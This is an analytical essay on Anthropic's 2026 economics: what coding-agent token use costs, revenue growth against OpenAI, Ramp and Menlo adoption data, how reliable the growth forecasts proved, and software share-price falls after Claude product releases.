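Suppose a developer types one line into Claude Code, asking it to fix a checkout page that adds tax twice. Claude Code sends the model that line along with its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, say 20,000 tokens in all. The model returns a request to search the code for the word "tax." Claude Code runs the search and sends back the result.

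The model doesn't retain the first exchange, so Claude Code has to send everything again with the search result added at the end. It does this again each time the model opens a file, edits it, runs the tests or reads the error message. *FlowPlan* (2026) gives this as the reason agents use so many tokens, because the total grows with both the number of calls and the amount of earlier conversation that each call repeats.

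If the fix takes 40 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation (500 from the model and 1,500 from the tools), the last call has 98,000 input tokens. Over all 40 calls, the model reads 2.36 million tokens and writes 20,000.

Most of the 2.36 million are repeats, and Anthropic charges less for those. *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the cost of a task as

cost = U + cC + pO

where U is the number of new input tokens, C the number of repeated ones that the system has stored (or "cached"), and O the number of output tokens. The weights c and p are the prices of a cached token and an output token compared with a new input token. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so p is 5. Caching can take up to 90% off the input price, which makes c about 0.1.

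| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 98,000 | $4.00 | $0.392 |
| Cached input | 2,262,000 | $0.40 | $0.905 |
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.400 |
| Total | 2,380,000 | | $1.697 |

The developer's employer pays about $1.70. On the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 the same tokens would cost $0.85, and on the top-of-the-range Fable 5.1 they would cost $4.24. (These are autumn 2026 prices, and the amounts for May would have been somewhat different.)

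A chat question with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs 1.2 cents on Opus 5.5. The bug fix uses about 2,400 times as many tokens and costs about 140 times as much. Long tasks are especially expensive because the agent resends all the earlier tokens at each step. If the fix had taken 20 calls instead of 40, it would have used a third of the tokens and cost $0.72.

The example is invented, but experiments give similar ratios. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round coding chat and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

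*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured one firm's use of Claude Code and found that each call sent around 480,000 tokens, nearly five times the largest call in the example. The cache supplied 99.3% of them, which cut the bill by 88.6%. At Opus 5.5 prices, a single call of that size would still cost about 20 cents, excluding the model's output.

#### More revenue from the same customers

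A firm with 1,000 developers on Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, which charges $20 a month per seat plus usage, would pay $240,000 a year if nobody used the agent. If each developer had it do ten such fixes every working day, usage would add about $339,000 in 28 days, or $4.4 million of run rate under Anthropic's formula. The firm's annualized spending would rise almost twentyfold without Anthropic gaining a customer.

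Usage-based billing produced 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's flat-rate consumer plans don't charge this way, and Asplund cites this difference as a main reason Anthropic closed the gap so quickly.

The S-1 suggests that this effect was large. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers was paying about nine times what the same group paid a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.38 billion in 2025 to $16.96 billion in 2026. If the 900% holds for all customers and for those quarters, existing customers paid about $12.4 billion of the 2026 revenue, and their extra spending made up roughly 70% of the growth. Companies define this measure in different ways, so the 70% is approximate, but new customers would be the main cause only under a very unusual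 definition.

Growth in usage also had to make up for price cuts, which Anthropic estimated took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over that period.

### Counting firms with Ramp's payment data

Ramp, which provides business payment cards and handles invoices, publishes a monthly index of how many of its American customers pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that a firm counts as an adopter if it made any payment for an AI product that month. Because the index is based on payments, it doesn't depend on surveys of managers or on information released by Anthropic or OpenAI.

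Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI in April 2026. The table's October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and its December and January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The July figures come from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, and the latest ones come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

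| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July 2026 | almost 44% | almost 40% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The rows before and after April may not be comparable. Сизов says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, with 41% to OpenAI's 39%. If the figures were comparable, OpenAI would have gained almost seven points in a month, after gaining almost nothing in the previous year. More likely, Ramp revised its sample or its method. VentureBeat (2026) put the sample at over 50,000 businesses in May, and Benaich gives more than 85,000 by October. Both sets of figures show Anthropic moving ahead in the spring.

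VentureBeat also wrote that more "American businesses" were now paying for Claude than for ChatGPT, but the data cover only Ramp's customers. Those customers lean towards technology companies, and Сизов points out that many large corporations manage their spending through providers such as American Express instead. Ramp's count presumably also excludes Claude purchases made through Amazon accounts, since those payments go to Amazon.

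Anthropic's rise in the index didn't come mainly from firms dropping OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of the firms paid for some AI product. The shares paying each of the two companies, 44.8% and 40.6%, add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the firms, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both.

#### Why the index can't settle the revenue question

The index counts every firm equally, so a design studio with one $20 subscription weighs as much as a bank that spends millions. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while a typical firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of what Ramp's customers paid to OpenAI and Anthropic.

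OpenAI could therefore have had more firms as customers but less revenue than Anthropic, or the reverse. The index also leaves out consumers, who still supplied around half of OpenAI's revenue in May.

The share of firms in Ramp's index paying Anthropic doubled between December and April. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between the end of December and 6 April, and by the end of April it was probably around $40 billion, over four times its December level. If Ramp's customers were typical, the average paying firm must also have doubled its spending, which fits the retention figure in the S-1.

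By autumn, Ramp's spending data no longer matched Anthropic's growth. In October, Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens than in September, while Anthropic's own run rate grew by about 14%. Perhaps the growth had moved to large corporations and cloud accounts that Ramp doesn't track. The gap is a good reason not to use Ramp's data to estimate Anthropic's total sales.

#### Coders and everyone else

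Ramp, which began splitting AI spending by department in November, found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October. If the same share applied to Anthropic's growth up to May, engineering teams accounted for about $27 billion of the $38 billion increase. The 72% covers every AI supplier and a sample heavy with technology firms, so the true figure could easily be several billion dollars lower. Coding still looks like the main cause of the growth, whether programmers used Claude Code or something else.

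This is also the closest thing to outside evidence on Cowork. Customer service made up another 13.3% of spending in October, but that probably went to chatbots that answer customers, which isn't what Cowork does. That leaves under 15%, across all suppliers, for the sales, legal, finance and other office staff that Anthropic designed Cowork for. Engineers may use Cowork too, but it probably contributed only a small part of the run rate in May, four months after its launch.

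### The Menlo Ventures survey

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, surveyed 495 people in charge of AI purchases at American companies between 7 and 25 November 2025. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on language models, up from 24% a year earlier. OpenAI's share was 27%, down from 50% in 2023, and Google's was 21%. In coding, they estimated Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

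Menlo discloses in its report that it is an investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic listed the firm among the significant investors in the funding round it announced in February. Menlo therefore had a financial interest in the survey's results. An independent research company helped run the survey, but Menlo built the model that turned the answers into market shares.

Menlo also estimated spending indirectly. Respondents reported how much of their AI workload ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published financial figures. Workload share can differ from spending share, because a firm that splits its work evenly between an expensive model and a cheap one spends more on the expensive one.

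Anthropic's accounts now allow a rough check of the 40% share. Menlo estimated that companies spent $12.5 billion in 2025 on access to models for their own software, and 40% of that would be $5 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue for the year, including subscriptions, was $4.585 billion, so the estimate of either its share or the market's size was too high. Menlo's market total also excludes models that run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which makes $5 billion even less plausible.

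The survey is better evidence of the direction of the market. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) covered a smaller Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders from the middle of that year, in which Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in sales of model access to enterprises. OpenAI's total revenue that summer was still almost three times Anthropic's. Anthropic could be first with corporate developers and a distant second overall because ChatGPT's subscribers brought in so much revenue for OpenAI.

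Both surveys predate the steep growth of 2026, so they can't explain it directly. They show that Anthropic was already strong in coding when the use of agents took off. In November 2025, agents by Menlo's definition made up only 16% of the AI systems that enterprises had running and 27% of those at start-ups. Most customers had yet to start using agents, which multiply token use.

### How much depends on a few buyers

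Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. Sacra reports that none supplied more than 10% and that the top five supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue. If both figures cover the same five firms, those firms supplied about 29% of first-half revenue.

If five customers accounted for 29% of Anthropic's run rate in May, they contributed nearly $14 billion of the $47 billion. Without them, the run rate would have been about $33 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's estimated $27 billion. All five leaving at once is very unlikely, but losing an average one of the five would have reduced the run rate by more than it grew in a typical week that spring.

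Nearly half of revenue also comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing AI services. For these sales, Anthropic evidently counts the firm that uses Claude as the customer in its S-1, not the cloud provider that bills for it. If three providers share almost half of the revenue, at least one of them must handle more than 10%. Anthropic therefore depends on these three providers in addition to the five customers.

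Some buyers also compete with Anthropic, sometimes because it has entered their market. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product. Cursor now builds one of its own models on a Chinese model that anyone can download. In its post on the April crossing, Ramp described the cost of switching between Claude Code and Codex as minimal.

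Anthropic faces a different kind of risk with the 5% to 7% of revenue that came from customers it later found had broken its rules. It earned that money, but it loses such revenue when it enforces its terms, even if the customers want to stay.

### Wasteful use

Under consumption billing, customers pay for the tokens they use whether or not the results are useful, so failed attempts also bring in revenue. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four attempts at the same problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Using more tokens didn't reliably give better results. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also generally used more tokens on problems they failed to solve than on ones they solved.

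Two versions of Claude in that study used far more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5 did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more. Those models are old now, but if newer versions of Claude also use more tokens for the same work, part of Anthropic's revenue per customer comes from that extra use. Ramp made a related complaint in its post, that Anthropic earns more when it steers people to expensive models for work that a cheap one could do. It said the same is true of OpenAI.

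Some employers made things worse by rewarding use for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber ranked its engineers by how much they used AI tools, particularly Claude Code, before it ran through its budget. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while competing for titles such as "Token Legend." Some had agents do research for hours just to use more tokens.

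#### The half-billion-dollar month

One client spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, according to an unnamed consultant quoted in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026).

The amount is hard to believe. Opus 5.5 costs about 45 cents per million tokens with the mix of cached, new and output tokens measured in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, so Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost about $27 million. The client would have needed more than 18 times as many tokens to spend $500 million at that rate, even though Meta's total came during a contest that encouraged waste. Higher prices in the spring, or software that made poor use of the cache, could make that multiple much smaller, and nothing in the S-1 rules the story out. But it seems at least as likely that the $500 million figure has a misplaced zero or covers a whole year.

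If the claim is true and all the revenue fell within the 28 days used to calculate the May figure, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate. Subtracting that and another $3.3 billion for customers who broke the rules leaves Anthropic at about $37 billion, $10 billion above the estimate for OpenAI.

#### Caps on use, and what happened next

Some customers were already cutting back by the time of the May announcement. Axios reported that Microsoft had canceled most of its Claude Code licenses, partly over cost, and that Uber's chief operating officer found AI costs "harder to justify." A few days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that customers were becoming aware of how much they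 spent on Claude.

Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). SemiAnalysis adds that staff can ask to exceed the limit. The cap is generous enough to restrict only extreme use, since it would pay for almost 900 of the $1.70 bug fixes described above, or about 40 every working day. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year and took this as a hint of what Uber thinks the tools are worth.

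The usual reply to these worries is that customers kept buying. Axios noted in June that Anthropic kept beating its own growth targets. The run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July and, according to the amended S-1, reached about $81 billion on 31 October (Sacra estimates $80 billion). If waste had made up a large part of the $47 billion, the run rate should have fallen, or at least stalled, as firms brought in caps over the summer. Customers also signed more long-term commitments, which raised contracted revenue not yet delivered from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September.

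Payment data also show little sign of AI agents running up bills unsupervised. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of Ramp customers' weekly token use in the third quarter, down from 9.8% in late 2025. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be about 14%. Employees still seem to start most of the work during office hours, which limits the scope for both runaway spending and growth without more users.

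Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blamed a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', along with customers' objections to the company keeping data from its Fable model, and mentioned claims that usage is weak in summer. Сизов reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, and Kharazian credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, which developers were increasingly choosing. Such competition probably threatens Anthropic's lead more than caps do, since developers on a budget can get the same work done with a cheaper rival.

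## Growth projections and how they fared

Whether Anthropic keeps its lead depends on how fast each company grows, and past forecasts of that growth have been inaccurate. The main forecasts from late 2025 and early 2026, including Anthropic's own, predicted that the company would pass OpenAI months later than it did.

### Epoch AI's two curves

The research group Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's annualized revenue from the time it first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's curve multiplied by about 10 each year and OpenAI's by 3.4. The curves would meet in August 2026, at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% range for the date from February 2026 to April 2027. The projection had been published by 20 February, when gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026) discussed it.

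The meeting date comes from a short calculation. If Anthropic starts at A and multiplies its run rate by a each year, it is at A × a^t after t years. OpenAI, starting at B and growing by a factor of b, is at B × b^t. The two are equal when

t = ln(B/A) / ln(a/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The run rates at the end of 2025 were about $9 billion and $20 billion, which gives:

- Gap ratio: 20 ÷ 9 = 2.22, and ln(2.22) = 0.80
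- Growth ratio: 10 ÷ 3.4 = 2.94, and ln(2.94) = 1.08
- Time to meet: 0.80 ÷ 1.08 = 0.74 years, or about nine months

That puts the crossing in late September 2026, at about $50 billion. Epoch AI's date is a little earlier because its curves are fitted to years of data and don't pass exactly through the December figures.

Modest changes in the growth rates move the date a long way:

| Anthropic's yearly growth | OpenAI's yearly growth | Basis | Crossing, starting from the end of 2025 |
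|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.4-fold | Epoch AI's main curves | September 2026 |
| 7-fold | 3.4-fold | Anthropic's pace since July 2025 | February 2027 |
| 4-fold | 2.2-fold | The companies' own plans, as reported | May 2027 |

Epoch AI found that a curve with a bend in July 2025 fit Anthropic's revenue moderately better than a straight tenfold trend. Using that curve moved its estimate of when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's to December 2026.

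Garfinkle quotes a similar forecast from Amodei, who predicted in December 2025 that Anthropic would pass OpenAI within a year. That was sooner than the companies' internal plans implied, but still eight or nine months too late.

### Why the crossing came early

Anthropic's run rate grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in mid-May, doubling about every eight weeks. At that pace, it would grow about 90-fold in a year. OpenAI was growing more slowly than its earlier trend, at roughly 2.5-fold a year up to late March.

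With growth rates of 90 and 2.5, the formula gives a crossing around 22 March, close to the earlier estimate of 23 March because both rely on much the same figures. If only OpenAI's growth had slowed, the crossing would have come in late July, whereas if only Anthropic's had sped up, it would have come at the end of March. Anthropic's acceleration therefore explains nearly all of the error.

The next table extends the two trends from the end of 2025 and compares them with the reported run rates.

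| Date | Anthropic on trend | Anthropic reported | OpenAI on trend | OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | $21bn | $47bn | $31bn | about $27bn (interpolated) |
| End of September | $50bn | $71bn | $50bn | nearly $50bn |
| End of October | $61bn | $81bn | – | – |
| End of November | – | – | $61bn | about $50bn |

OpenAI was almost exactly on its old trend at the end of September, before its growth stalled. Anthropic was at more than twice its trend in May but only about a third above it by the end of October. A tenfold rise over 2026 would take Anthropic to $90 billion on 31 December, only 11% more than it reported for October. The projected yearly growth rate could therefore turn out about right, even though the projected date for Anthropic to overtake OpenAI was five months off.

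Epoch AI correctly projected that Anthropic would probably overtake OpenAI, and a crossover in late March falls within its 90% range. But it warned that the range covered only statistical noise in the data and wasn't a full forecast. It couldn't have predicted the surge in demand for coding agents from past revenue, which showed statistical evidence of a slowdown just before growth sped up. In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues," but Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than the extrapolation.

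Extrapolating from the spring instead would have been a much bigger mistake, because ninety-fold growth from $47 billion gives a run rate of more than $4 trillion by May 2027.

### What Amodei meant by "80 times"

At Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May, Amodei described the first quarter's growth in revenue and usage as "if you were to annualize it, 80x growth per year," as transcribed on CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*.

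An annual pace of 80-fold means that revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, because four triplings multiply it by 81. Anthropic's run rate also roughly tripled, from about $9 billion at the start of the quarter to about $28 billion at the end, assuming steady growth between its March and April figures. Booked revenue grew less, by a factor of about 2.3 from the previous quarter, because quarterly totals average out the growth within each quarter.

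Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in the text that the figure was annualized, but the headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, left this out. An 80-fold rise within the quarter would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.

A video description reproduced by CEOInterviews makes a different mistake by calling the 80-fold figure year-on-year growth. If first-quarter revenue in 2026 had been 80 times what it was a year earlier, Anthropic would have taken in only $59 million in the first quarter of 2025. But it began that year with a run rate of about $1 billion, or about $250 million a quarter. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of the first half of 2025.

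Amodei was explaining why Anthropic was short of computing capacity. According to VentureBeat, it had tried to plan for growth of 10-fold a year.

### The slowdown after May

Growth was much slower from mid-May onwards, as the doubling times show. (A doubling time is how long the run rate would take to double at the pace of the period.)

| Period | Run rate at start and end | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
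|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-May | $9bn to $47bn | 8 weeks | about 90-fold |
| Mid-May to end of July | $47bn to $65bn | over 5 months | 4.7-fold |
| August and September | $65bn to $71bn | about 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| October | $71bn to $81bn | about 5 months | 4.7-fold |

The second row depends on when in May Anthropic passed $47 billion. If that happened as late as the 27th, the doubling time was about four and a half months.

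In mid-October, before Anthropic had published any third-quarter accounts, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) pointed out the weak stretch. A run rate of $65 billion in July implied revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. Subtracting that from the $16.8 billion reported for the quarter left $11.4 billion for August and September, or $5.7 billion a month, so sales had barely grown. Blodget also thought it telling that Anthropic hadn't given investors a run rate for September.

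The later filing supports the arithmetic, since the run rate of $71 billion at the end of September was less than 10% above July's. But Blodget's broader suggestion that the AI bubble might be close to bursting looks weaker after October, when Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate. That is more than $2 billion a week, slightly above its average between January and mid-May.

The drop in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47% overstates the slowdown. Anthropic added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion, about a fifth less, in the third. Adding another $6.8 billion would have produced growth of only 59%, because revenue was already so much higher. Most of the fall in the percentage is therefore due to Anthropic's size, and only the smaller dollar increase still needs explaining.

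### Explanations for the third quarter

Competition from rival models is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate grew by about 70% that quarter, when Anthropic's growth was slowest, and then stalled in October as Anthropic's growth picked up. Ramp's payment data also support this explanation, and Mowshowitz called OpenAI's Astra impressive.

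**Complaints about Anthropic's own models** are harder to assess. Mowshowitz says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but gives no usage figures for them. The complaints may just restate the first explanation, because customers judge a model against the alternatives.

Data-retention terms put some customers off Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic discusses the issue in its prospectus, but nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales.

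The evidence for a seasonal dip is mixed. Holidays can move Anthropic's run rate, August is a slow month for office work, and the October rebound is consistent with a seasonal cause. But OpenAI had its best quarter of the year over the same summer, and Blodget points out that growth should have recovered in September if the dip were seasonal.

Price cuts are the only cause with a dollar figure. Without the reduction of about $600 million that Nolan reports, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. That sum would account for nearly half of the $1.4 billion shortfall in added dollars, but only if customers would have used as many tokens at the old prices, and some surely wouldn't have.

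Blodget also suggested that Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to meet demand, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence of what customers wanted. Anthropic spent heavily on short-term capacity that quarter, which suggests a shortage, but the extra capacity would also have eased it. He also raised the possibility that customers were moving some work to cheaper Chinese models. He says usage data show this but gives no numbers.

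Several of these causes probably operated at once, and the published figures can't separate them. Competition seems likely to have mattered most.

### One step, or a continuing trend?

In August, You and Bye asked whether the surge would last. They looked mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue, since some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking its rival. Combined annualized revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion.

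One possible explanation is that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and revenue jumped as customers adopted them. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern with ChatGPT, rising from about $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion annualized in 2023, before growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. On this view, growth is a series of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off as the market fills. Growth from coding would now be close to leveling off, and fast growth would return only if AI crossed another threshold, such as handling large projects alone or automating office work outside programming.

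The other reading is that revenue will keep passing new thresholds. Growth on this scale has already lasted longer than it does at ordinary software companies, and each year without a slowdown makes it more plausible that AI companies follow a different growth pattern.

You and Bye think much depends on whether revenue comes from progress in the models or from diffusion, the spread of an existing ability to more customers. Diffusion runs out after a few years. Progress can continue, but it sustains revenue growth only if each new ability leads to another round of adoption. Revenue totals alone can't distinguish the two, because a firm that starts using a coding agent in March adds to sales in the same way in both cases.

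They did see signs of slowing within the year. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Growth has slowed further since then. Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion total $131 billion, about 25% more than in August. That is equivalent to growth of roughly 2.4-fold a year, slower than in 2024 or 2025. This fits the single-step reading somewhat better, but a few months of data from companies that count cloud sales differently aren't enough to be sure.

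You and Bye also extended the trend and found that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, and argue that either growth slows well before then or AI transforms the economy.

### The forecast for 2028

Anthropic is projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to two unnamed people cited in Wang's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. Before the company's stock-market listing, bankers and investors were valuing it by multiplying such forecasts by a figure based on similar companies. Looking two years ahead is unusual and makes the price look lower. A $1 trillion valuation is about 15 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but only about five times the 2028 forecast.

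Anthropic's earlier forecasts were far too low:

| Forecast | Reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate to double or nearly triple in 2026, from $9 billion | Reuters, October 2025 | Tripled by about the end of March |
| Revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 | The Information | Passed by about 10 July |
| Revenue of $55 billion in 2027 | The Information | 2026 revenue alone is on course for about $53 billion |
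| Revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028 | The Information, November 2025 | Run rate passed $70 billion around the end of September 2026 |

The first and last rows come from Bellan (2025), *Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028*, and the middle two from Muppidi, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*. The $53 billion is the $33.2 billion Anthropic booked in the first nine months plus a quarter of October's run rate.

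The new forecast may not prove too low as the old ones did, because Anthropic made those before coding agents took off. The new one leaked after that surge, while the company was preparing to sell shares. Ehsan notes that the S-1 contains no forecast, so the 2028 figure doesn't have the legal weight of the filed accounts.

To reach $195 billion in 2028, Anthropic would need to grow by about 70% a year from its October run rate until the middle of 2028. It grew at about that pace in August and September, its slowest stretch of 2026. You and Bye point out that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, and Anthropic would have to come fairly close to that rate with sales already above $80 billion.

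## Software share prices after Anthropic's product releases

On 28 May 2026, the news site Semafor wrote in a short report on Anthropic's funding round that the company had released new coding and finance tools over several months, "in a blow to software stocks." Semafor thus attributed falls in other software companies' share prices to Anthropic's releases, but it didn't name the companies or say when or how far their shares fell. It also didn't say that these companies had lost customers or that their customers' money had gone to Anthropic.

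Several groups of shares fell sharply within days of an Anthropic release. But those days account for only part of software's bad start to the year, and by October software shares as a whole had more than recovered.

### Five releases and the shares that fell

On 18 January, Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) linked a dip in software shares to the launch of Cowork. A much bigger drop followed the 30 January release of plug-ins that adapted Cowork to legal, sales, marketing and data work. Anthropic had presented the plug-ins as a fairly minor update, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026).

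On Tuesday 3 February, investors sold shares in companies that publish legal and financial information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). They included Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters and the Westlaw legal database. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that an S&P software index lost 4% that day, or more than $285 billion in market value.

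Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it promoted for financial research. Wolf (2026) reported in *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble* that financial-data companies' shares fell that afternoon.

Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans code for weaknesses and suggests fixes, on 20 February. Shares in security companies fell, as reported in *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, and in Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). IBM's shares fell on the next trading day, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM mainframes. Reuters covered the fall in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026).

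The last episode before Semafor's sentence was on 5 May, when Anthropic released ten agents for banks, insurers and asset managers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026) reported.

| Release | Falls in share price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork plug-ins, 30 January | On 3 February: LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13%, FactSet 10.5% | Reuters; *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* for Thomson Reuters |
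| Opus 4.6, 5 February | FactSet 10%, S&P Global 4.2%, Nasdaq 3.7%, Moody's 3.3% | Nolan for FactSet; Wolf for the rest |
| Claude Code Security, 20 February | Same day: JFrog nearly 25%, Okta over 9%, CrowdStrike nearly 8% | CSIS for JFrog; Stocktwits for the rest |
| COBOL announcement, 23 February | IBM 13.2% | Reuters |
| Ten finance agents, 5 May | FactSet up to 8.1%, Morningstar over 3% | Bloomberg |

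Wolf's and Bloomberg's figures are from the middle of the trading day, so the closing falls may have differed. The security shares kept falling after the weekend. CSIS reports that CrowdStrike fell about another 11% on 23 February, bringing its loss over two trading days to about 18%.

The companies whose shares fell matched the products Anthropic announced, which is the best evidence that Anthropic set off these falls. Legal publishers fell after the legal plug-in, data vendors after the finance model, and IBM after the announcement about COBOL. Some shares also rose after Anthropic announced on 24 February that Cowork would connect to existing products such as DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, at an event in which Thomson Reuters' chief executive took part. Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters then gained 11% and RELX 5.5%.

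### How AI could cost software companies money

Companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow rent out their programs online, usually for a fee per user. This is called "software as a service," or SaaS, and some investors called the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse." If a firm pays $100 a month for each of its 1,000 salespeople to use customer-records software, the vendor gets $1.2 million a year.

**Fewer users.** If agents take over the routine work and the firm needs only 800 salespeople, the vendor's revenue falls to $960,000, even though the customer is happy with the product. A Schroders analyst told Reuters that AI threatened "the traditional model of charging per software user" by letting businesses manage with fewer staff. But license growth can also slow for other reasons. The investment firm Goelzer noted in its *Weekly Market Update* (2026) that license growth had already begun to slow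 along with hiring.

**Home-made software.** The firm could also cancel the subscription and have its own programmers build a replacement with a coding agent. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) describes this as the main fear behind the selloff. But the firm would also have to keep the replacement running, secure it, connect it to its other systems and satisfy its regulators. Goelzer gives these as reasons why large organizations change software slowly.

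**Agents as the interface.** A firm may also keep a program but have its staff use it only through an agent. For example, a salesperson asks an agent which contracts expire next month, and the agent looks up the answer in the vendor's database. The vendor still has the data, but it has fewer chances to sell extra features, and the customer would hardly notice if a cheaper database replaced the vendor's.

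The vendor can charge for the agent's access, however. Markets Media's *Anthropic introduces agents for financial services* reports that Anthropic's finance tools connect to FactSet, Morningstar and S&P's data service. These companies' shares were among those that fell when the May agents came out. Anthropic could become their competitor or a new way for them to sell data, depending largely on what they can charge for access.

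Large firms' most important systems are probably the safest. Nolan quotes Gartner's analysts, who thought Cowork might disrupt individual office tasks but was "not a replacement for SaaS applications managing critical business operations."

### Separating a company's fall from the market's

On 3 February the whole American market fell, so part of each company's loss had nothing to do with that company. Economists separate the two with an event study. They use an earlier period to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, predict its return on the day of the event, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

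abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift, which is close to zero for most shares. The example uses Reuters' figures for that day, when the S&P 500 fell 0.84%. It sets α to zero and uses invented values for β.

| 3 February 2026 | FactSet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Actual return | −10.5% | −2.9% |
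| β (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Predicted return | −0.84% | −1.01% |
| Abnormal return | −9.7% | −1.9% |

Shares also move for no obvious reason. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, FactSet's fall is more than six standard deviations, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Microsoft's fall is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

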